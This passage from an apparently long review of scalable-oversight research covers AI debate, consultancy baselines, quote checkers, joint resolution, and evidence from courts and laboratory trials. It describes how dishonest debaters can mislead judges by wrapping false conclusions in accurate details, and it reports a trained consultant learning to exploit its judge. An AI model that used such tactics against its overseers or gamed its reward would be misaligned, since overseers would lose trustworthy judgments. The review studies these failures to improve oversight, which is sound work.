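| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when it checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and the checker rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description showed that the government had paid but gave no indication of whether there was a dispute. The checker should have replied that the text did not address the claim, but it replied "no", which damaged the honest side's credibility.

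In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received confirmation, and concluded that the whole argument was sound. A dishonest debater can encourage this mistake by surrounding a false conclusion with accurate details.

In both cases, the judge gave one check too much weight. Suppose a debate has left the judge 98% sure that Alice is the honest debater. The checker catches every false claim but also rejects one true claim in ten, and one in five of a liar's claims is false. A claim by an honest debater then fails the check 10% of the time, and a claim by a liar fails

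0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the time.

If one of Alice's claims fails a check, the odds that she is honest should fall by a factor of 2.8, from 49:1 to 17.5:1. The judge should still be about 95% sure that she is honest. A judge who treats the failed check as proof of dishonesty would have done better without the check.

The larger judge lost about 28 of 318 debates after one check, compared with six without any, and this harm is too big to be chance. The harm to the smaller judge is less certain. The perfect score with 20 checks means little because it comes from only 39 debates, and the judge would have lost fewer than one of those at the rate without checks.

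The dishonest side was also unusually weak. A judge who knew nothing about the invented world still rejected the dishonest answer 98% of the time, so checks could barely raise the judge's accuracy but could lower it a lot. The experiment did not measure how often the judge would have chosen correctly from the question and answers alone. A more reliable checker would prevent many of the larger judge's mistakes, but it would not stop a judge from choosing irrelevant claims to check.

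### Advisors who settle the dispute

Another approach is to spare the judge from deciding between two opposed cases. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two advisors who have given different answers look for the point that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, each advisor either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and decides.

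The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisors was right at first. They compared the method with double consultancy and with debate, in which the advisors could not change their answers. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows their average accuracy over three sets of questions, next to the accuracy of the better advisor's first answers.

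| Advisors | Unaided judge | Double consultancy | Debate | Joint resolution | Better advisor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

Joint resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisors, judge and question set, and eight of those gains were statistically significant. Judges averaged 49.2% accuracy with debate, slightly below the 50% expected from picking one of the two advisors at random. They did better when the advisors never answered each other.

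The benefit depended on the judge's ability. The weakest judges gained 6.3 points on average over debate, while stronger ones did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching the advisors attack each other, while weak judges find it easier to check an agreed answer.

The weak judges showed little sign of checking anything. When the advisors agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy of joint resolution therefore depends almost entirely on how often the advisors were right when they agreed. For the first pair, it was lower than the judge would have achieved by always trusting Claude.

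Agreement between two advisors can also hide a mistake that a debate would have left visible, because a judge who sees them agree has little reason to look further. On the hardest questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude settled on the wrong answer about three times in five, although one of them had started with the right answer.

The researchers assume that the advisors are honest, and say that a dishonest one would be about equally dangerous in debate and in joint resolution. Their own data suggest that joint resolution is more vulnerable. GPT-4o adopted its partner's answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, so a persistent liar might easily have persuaded it, whereas a debate would at least have required it to keep objecting.

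## Evidence from courts and laboratory trials of adversarial argument

Courts relied on opposed advocates long before anyone proposed debate between AI systems. In the adversarial procedure of English and American courts, each side's lawyer gathers and presents the evidence, while in the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge does most of the investigating. Economists have worked out when opposed advocates should reveal the truth, and experimenters have compared the two procedures in the laboratory.

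### Why opposed interests can reveal the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people know the facts and can withhold them, but cannot misstate them. Suppose a judge is setting damages and the full evidence supports $70,000. The plaintiff gains by producing missing evidence if the judge leans towards $50,000, and the defendant gains by doing so if the judge leans towards $90,000. Both sides stop wanting to add evidence only when the judge reaches $70,000. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, summarise the result as showing that even an unsophisticated decision-maker reaches a fully informed decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

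The result requires that some party always gains by correcting a wrong decision, that this party holds the proof, and that nobody can fake evidence. Debaters who argue for opposite answers meet the first condition by design. The QuALITY experiments with quote checkers come close to meeting the other two. The result no longer applies when an honest debater faces an obfuscated argument, because that debater does not hold the proof.

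Later theorists changed these conditions. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, let each side choose what evidence to generate and found that most zero-sum conflicts still lead to full revelation. However, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that adding a second party can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence is costly. Each party expects the other's evidence to bring the decision-maker closer to its own view, so it has less reason to disclose its own.

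A judge can also learn from a party's silence. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin finds that an arbitrator does better by hearing two interested parties than by investigating, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are.

An invented case shows how this can happen. A dispute between Ann and Ben depends on one fact, which is equally likely to favour either of them. Ann has an 80% chance of knowing the fact and Ben has a 40% chance, and each reveals it only if it helps their own case. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds the fact 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the decision is right 80% of the time. An arbitrator who hears both parties can rule against Ann whenever neither reveals the fact. This arbitrator is always right when the fact favours Ben, and is right 80% of the time when it favours Ann because she reveals it that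 often, so overall accuracy is 90%. The advantage in this example disappears if Ann and Ben are equally likely to know the fact, as two copies of one model would be.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked whether it is cheaper to have one neutral investigator or two advocates search for evidence. In a simple version of their model, there may be evidence for option A, option B, both or neither. Searching for evidence for each option costs K and succeeds with probability x. The employer cannot observe the search and can only tie pay to the decision, which is A, B or no change. Evidence for both options cancels out and leads to no change.

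An advocate for A who earns w if A wins will succeed with probability x(1 − x), by finding evidence when the opponent finds none. The search is worthwhile if

w · x(1 − x) ≥ K.

Now suppose a single investigator earns w whenever the decision is A or B. One search produces such a decision with probability x, and two searches do so with probability 2x(1 − x). The second search is worthwhile only if

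w · [2x(1 − x) − x] = w · x(1 − 2x) ≥ K.

The second search adds little because it may find evidence that cancels what the first found. If x is 0.4 and each search costs $1,000, an advocate needs a prize of about $4,170 and the investigator needs $12,500. The expected payment is $2,000 in total for two advocates and $6,000 for the investigator. If x is 0.5 or more, no prize can make the investigator search both sides.

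Debate training creates a similar incentive, since each debater's reward depends on the verdict. The argument assumes that advocates cannot forge evidence and that the employer cannot pay for evidence directly. *Partisan Advocates* relaxes the second assumption and still finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones.

The economist Gordon Tullock took the opposite view. In *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, Zywicki explains that Tullock compared litigation to an arms race. Each side spends money to offset the other's spending, and the side with the worse case spends its share on obscuring the truth. An inquisitorial judge has no reason to mislead anyone. Zywicki agrees that adversarial procedure costs more but thinks that theory alone cannot settle which procedure is more accurate. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*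 (2000) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, the parties know more but the inquisitor is neutral, and neither procedure is always better.

### Laboratory trials

In the early 1970s, a group at the University of North Carolina began testing these claims on students. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend in a tavern fight and claimed self-defence. The researchers told half of them to win for a client, with money depending partly on the verdict, and the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision. The students bought facts with points they would otherwise have kept, and each additional fact required more points. The researchers set the share of facts that favoured the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

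Partisan lawyers searched harder only when the evidence was against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with 20 for neutral lawyers. With 75% in their favour, they bought 18, compared with 23 for neutral lawyers, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The table shows how the facts they found and the facts they presented were split between two sides, X and Y.

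| Facts found, X–Y | Both lawyers neutral | Only X's lawyer partisan | Both lawyers partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |

Two partisan lawyers made a lopsided case look closer than it was, because the lawyer with the weaker side had collected more favourable facts. They did not give the judge more information overall, as pairs of lawyers presented 18 to 20 different facts under every procedure, with no significant differences.

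Lind and colleagues see the shift towards the weaker side as protection against an unlucky search. The extra searching corrects the balance if the first facts to emerge are unrepresentative, but if they are representative, it misleads the judge about how strong the better case is. The experiment cannot show which effect matters more, because the researchers fixed the proportions and nobody gave a verdict. Zywicki cites the group's earlier experiment on biased decision-makers, from 1972, as evidence that adversarial procedure may reduce their bias.

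In 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared how well inquisitorial and adversarial procedures uncovered hidden facts. Inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party had the decisive information, but adversarial procedure did better when the information was "correlated" (a term Zywicki quotes), meaning that the other party had some idea of what there was to find. Zywicki also credits adversarial procedure with uncovering private information, but cites Lind and colleagues, who did not vary which party knew a fact.

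Debates about a story hidden from the judge are an extreme case of correlated information, since both debaters have read all of it. The opposite case would be a model hiding something its critic knows nothing about, so that the critic could not know what to ask.

People like adversarial procedure whether or not it is accurate. Crombag (2003) reports in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that experimental subjects invariably prefer it, whichever system they are used to.

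### Opposed experts and maths problems

Boudreau and McCubbins ran the laboratory trial closest to AI debate, because its questions had known answers. They recruited 324 students to answer two-option maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test, with 60 seconds for each. Before each problem, they showed the correct answer to two randomly chosen students, the "experts". One expert earned 50 cents for each person who then answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for each person who answered wrongly. The people answering knew how the experts were paid but not which expert was which.

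In the basic version, each expert could only name an answer. Boudreau and McCubbins say in their introduction that this competition improved people's decisions, but in their results that it tended not to. The gain came from cases where both experts told the truth. When the experts contradicted each other, people had no way to tell who was lying.

In another version, the experts could give reasons and reply to each other, up to three times each. The expert with an interest in wrong answers always lied, and the other always told the truth. People who read these exchanges did significantly better than people who worked alone. The reasons must have helped, since the experts' answers always conflicted. However, many of the students could check these school problems, and no group read only one expert's reasons, so the experiment cannot show that the second expert was necessary.

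A $1 fine for lying made experts over a third more likely to tell the truth, even though a successful lie could earn them $5.50. A $15 fine was not significantly more effective. With the $15 fine, people were 56% more likely to answer correctly. Guaranteed fact-checking helped them about as much, but only because the experimenters replaced every false answer with the true one. Checking without a fine did not make the experts more truthful.

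### Lawyers and murder verdicts

Researchers cannot check verdicts in real trials against a known right answer, but they can measure how much those verdicts depend on the advocate. In Philadelphia, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) used this rotation to compare the two groups in a sample of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

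Many defendants later changed lawyers. Of those first assigned to the public defender, 59.2% still had one at the formal arraignment, as did 15.5% of the others. The defendants who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups by their original assignment and scaled up the difference. Life sentences, for example, went to 26.2% of those assigned private lawyers and 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. Dividing the gap by the difference in representation gives

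(26.2 − 19.5) / (0.592 − 0.155) ≈ 15 percentage points.

The table shows their preferred estimates, which also adjust for the defendant's record and the charges.

| Outcome | Average for those assigned private lawyers | Effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points (not significant) |
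| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21.3 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |

These are the sources of the paper's headline figures, a 19% fall in murder convictions and a 62% fall in life sentences. The result for convictions is fragile because its margin of error, about 11 percentage points, is as large as the effect, and it would not remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for the fall in life sentences is much stronger.

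The most likely cause is preparation. Appointed lawyers received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial, while public defenders were salaried and worked in pairs, with investigators.

This is weak evidence about persuading juries, since much of the benefit probably came from persuading clients to plead guilty to lesser charges. There is also some sign of an effect on acquittals. In 89 cases where one defendant had a public defender and another had an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients and 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients were acquitted of all charges. But nobody knows which defendants were guilty, so the study cannot show whether better lawyers made the verdicts more accurate.

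### What competitive debating can show

Debating tournaments produce thousands of verdicts, but these provide little evidence about whether debate helps judges find the truth. Organisers assign the sides, and judges reward the better performance without having to decide which side is right. Many motions concern policy or values and have no correct answer. Organisers also look for motions that both sides can defend, which excludes the questions on which the side arguing for the truth should have the greatest advantage.

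Win rates for each side are hard to interpret. If the side proposing a motion wins 55% of the time, it may have benefited from the order of speeches, the wording of the motion or a better case. Results can identify debaters who persuade well on either side. To learn whether their skill helps judges, researchers would need to compare how often these debaters win when arguing for right answers and for wrong ones, as Khan and colleagues did with models.

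Being assigned a side may also affect the debaters. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role shifts lawyers' beliefs, and how they interpret the evidence, towards their side. If the same happens in debate experiments, a person assigned the wrong answer may come to partly believe it, and a judge looking for signs of insincerity will find fewer.

### Differences from debate between AI systems

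Lawyers differ in skill, pay and time to prepare, and the Philadelphia results suggest that these differences can decide a case. Most of this inequality disappears when a model debates a copy of itself, so court evidence probably overstates the problem for self-play. The evidence applies more directly when a strong model debates a weaker critic.

Checked quotations also give a judge more reliable evidence than testimony from a witness who may be lying, but debates about code or maths usually have no equivalent to such quotations.

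Debaters who lie usually risk only losing the debate, not prosecution as witnesses under oath do. The experiment with opposed experts suggests that even small fines for lying could matter, but the experimenters could impose them because they knew the answers. An overseer who could reliably identify lies would have much less need for debate.

AI researchers also have an answer key, so they can measure accuracy where students of real trials can measure only how verdicts change.

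## Whether consultancy is a fair baseline, and how results are measured

Many of debate's clearest successes come from comparisons with consultancy, so they matter only if consultancy reasonably represents what an overseer would otherwise face. In the standard version, the advisor is randomly assigned an answer to defend, and it is wrong half the time. Since 2024, several researchers have objected that real advisors don't behave like that.

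### The case for the coin toss

Michael and colleagues meant the coin toss to imitate the worst case of training on human approval. In that case the model argues equally well for right and wrong answers, so the judge learns nothing from which answer it chooses.

One of the researchers behind the first consultancy experiments gave further reasons for assigned consultancy in a discussion of *Open consultancy* (Fabien Roger, 2024), the post that began the dispute. The researcher had never meant it as a practical way to answer questions, only as a way to compare methods of supervision. If an advisor is already right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% by agreeing with everything, which leaves little room for any method to show a benefit. Starting every judge at 50% makes the final accuracies comparable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* similarly defends the coin toss because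 a debate always has one right side and one wrong side.

The coin toss also greatly reduces the number of sessions needed to study how judges handle wrong answers. Observing 250 wrong answers would take about 2,500 sessions with an advisor who is right nine times in ten, compared with 500 when the advisor is wrong half the time.

### Letting the advisor choose

Roger proposed a tougher baseline. The advisor picks an answer and justifies it, the judge estimates the probability that the answer is right, and that probability is the advisor's reward in training. After training, the overseer adopts the advisor's answer. Even an advisor with hostile aims should learn to pick right answers if right answers are easier to argue for than wrong ones.

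Training a model in open consultancy could work even with a very unreliable judge. Suppose a judge gives right answers an average probability of 60% and wrong ones 50%, but individual verdicts vary wildly. A single debate before this judge would be only slightly more accurate than chance. A model rewarded over thousands of questions could still learn that right answers earn more reward on average, and then give them every time. Roger gave a 70% probability that trained open consultancy would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

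The researcher defending the coin toss replied that debate training has the same advantage. A model rewarded for winning debates also learns to choose the answer most likely to win, so open consultancy should be compared with debates in which the model chooses its answer. Roger agreed that debate has this advantage when it supplies the training reward.

Akbir Khan, who had worked on the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, disputed the premise that right answers are more convincing in consultancy. An expert could write one plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either, but in a debate the judge has to choose between them. If wrong answers are more convincing, a hostile advisor with a free choice will always defend a wrong answer, whereas an advisor who is assigned an answer will do so only half the time. Roger expected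 debate to work better for very capable systems but thought only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy tested only part of the proposal, because they did not train the advisor and scored the judge's verdict instead of the advisor's answer. In an online discussion with Kenton and colleagues, Roger asked for an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and checks whether it starts arguing for answers it believes are wrong. The baseline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is close to this experiment, because its model chose its own answers and learned to exploit the judge. This result is evidence against relying on a trained open consultant, though the experiment did not test whether the model knew which of its answers were wrong.

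### How accuracy can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge accepts an advisor's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the advisor is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%.

If the advisor is right nine times in ten, accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87%.

The judge is no better at telling right from wrong in the second case. A judge who deferred blindly would score 90%. The table also includes a stricter judge, since a good critic might make a judge stricter.

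| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, advisor right 50% of the time | Accuracy, advisor right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 85% | 81% |
| Original | 90% | 40% | 75% | 87% |
| Defers to the advisor | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The ranking reverses. The original judge does better than deferring to the advisor only if the advisor is right less than about 86% of the time (odds below 0.6/0.1, or six to one).

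For training, the strict judge is the most useful of the three. Out of 100 answers, 90 of which are right, the deferential judge rewards all ten wrong answers, the original judge four and the strict judge one. The strict judge also withholds the reward from 18 right answers, but Elasky and colleagues consider that less harmful than rewarding wrong ones. The rate of accepting wrong answers is not enough to evaluate a judge, since a judge who rejects everything has a perfect rate but teaches the model nothing.

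If researchers reported both acceptance rates, readers could calculate how accurate judges would be with an advisor of any reliability, and much of the dispute over the coin toss would disappear. But the calculation assumes that an advisor told to defend a wrong answer argues like one that chose it. A model that chooses a wrong answer has often made an honest mistake, probably on a question that is hard for the judge too. Judges may also become more trusting once they learn that an advisor is usually right. Assigned consultancy therefore cannot fully replace experiments in which the advisor chooses.

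### Both sides without rebuttal

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal by adding two intermediate formats. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together.

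| Format | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Accuracy is nine points higher with debate than with single consultancy. Giving the judge a case for each side accounts for four of those points, and letting the judge read the cases together accounts for three. The remaining two cover everything else about debate, and even they may not come from rebuttal, because only the debaters had trained against an opponent. Debate still had one clear advantage, which is that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill but not with the consultants', even in double consultancy.

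The result may be specific to stories hidden from the judge, where a second argument brings new quotations. On Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, a second consultant did not close the gap. A critic's willingness to disagree seems to matter more when the judge can already see all the evidence.

### What an agent gains by arguing for the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues responded to the problem of deference by proposing a measure that does not depend on how often the advisor is right. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would score very well on accuracy while providing no oversight.

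Their "agent score difference" is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the judge's confidence in the right answer after an agent argues for it, and p_F is the judge's confidence in the wrong answer after an agent argues for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the agent has no reason to be honest.

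In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a squared-error score instead, because a logarithmic score can become infinite. Their formula then simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), twice the gap between the judge's confidence in an honest agent and in a dishonest one. The table gives their results on GSM8K, with ranges covering different numbers of turns and speaking orders.

| Format | Agent score difference | Gap in confidence (points) |
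|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |

Debate beat consultancy by at least 50 points but beat the unaided judge by only seven to nine. Most of its apparent advantage over consultancy therefore comes from consultants making the judge do worse. The gain over the unaided judge is uncertain because the study used only 100 questions and reported no confidence intervals.

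Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame the conversation between judge and consultant, since a single argument without questions did no comparable harm. But they also gave the agents different instructions, which may explain why the consultants misled the judge more. They told the agents who wrote a single argument that an opponent would argue the other side, but told consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

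The measure can also predict how often an agent will choose to be honest, so that researchers need not assume 50% or 90%. If D is the score difference, the proposed probability is

e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β)),

where a smaller β means that the agent follows the reward more closely. With β set to 1, as in the paper, a typical consultancy score of 0.33 gives 58% and a debate score of 1.4 gives 80%. These percentages depend heavily on β, which nobody has measured.

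The choice of scoring rule can also change which judge scores higher. A second judge might have a confidence of 0.2 in an honest agent and 0.1 in a dishonest one. This judge scores higher than the one with 0.8 and 0.6 under the logarithmic version (0.69 against 0.29), but lower under the squared-error version (0.2 against 0.4). Both versions are averages, so they can hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst results as well, because a single piece of sabotaged code might cause a disaster.

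### When people defer

Deference may also explain part of a 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed those conversations. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about stories, the number of messages made no difference.

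Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Someone who knows 30% of the answers to two-option questions and guesses the rest would get 65% right. If, instead of guessing, they trusted a model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, they would get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% right, better than either alone, without having to detect any of the model's mistakes. With a model that is right 98% of the time, they would improve on the model by only 0.6 percentage points. The reanalysis cannot confirm that people did this, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more errors.

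Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects so that few participants would know the answers. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much as in double consultancy. Overall, accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's own 75%. People who read the arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the improvement was not significantly larger in the first group.

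The arguments did reduce deference. The average shift towards the model's answer was equivalent to moving from 50% to 74% confidence with the arguments, compared with 83% without them. People who read the arguments were also significantly more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong. This finding was exploratory, but it resembles what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges in open debate.

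In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, and the difference was not significant. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

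After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since a search that confirms any part of an answer can make all of it seem sound. Web pages may also have misled people on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Ten other people who searched without seeing an AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants. But this group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results can't establish whether confirmation bias was the cause.

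These results matter for debate because real overseers may know or guess which answer the system under review prefers. Most debate experiments hide that preference from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes limiting a single advisor's influence by accepting an answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), says that the null results apply only to these simple protocols and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. In 2025, the team knew of no published test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the advisor. Carro and colleagues' human experiments in 2026 did not provide such a test, because they again used assigned consultancy.

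### Weak liars, known answers and small samples

Nearly all these experiments rely on current models to simulate dishonest ones. Models did this badly in the failed code pilots, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that they argue less persuasively against their own opinions. The resulting bias is hard to correct because it could favor either debate or consultancy. A model that lies badly loses debates, which makes debate look better than it is, but it is also easier to catch in consultancy, which makes the baseline look better too.

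Models may also have seen the questions in training. A judge that remembers an answer will do well in any format, so researchers either test an unaided judge or, like Carro and colleagues, ask each judge for an answer before the debate. Asking first may make people reluctant to change their minds. Neither method reveals whether the debaters remember the answer. If they do, their memory could help the honest side in a way that would not carry over to unsolved problems.

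Many of the samples are too small to reliably detect the effects being tested. An experiment needs about 250 independent judgments per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85%, and about 900 to detect one from 80% to 85%. The live human comparison of 2023 had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Reusing judges and questions usually raises the number of judgments needed.

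Prompts can also favour one format. Researchers studying debate have good reason to refine its prompts until the debates work, but less reason to refine the baseline's prompts as carefully. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a simpler prompt for one judge halved debate's lead.
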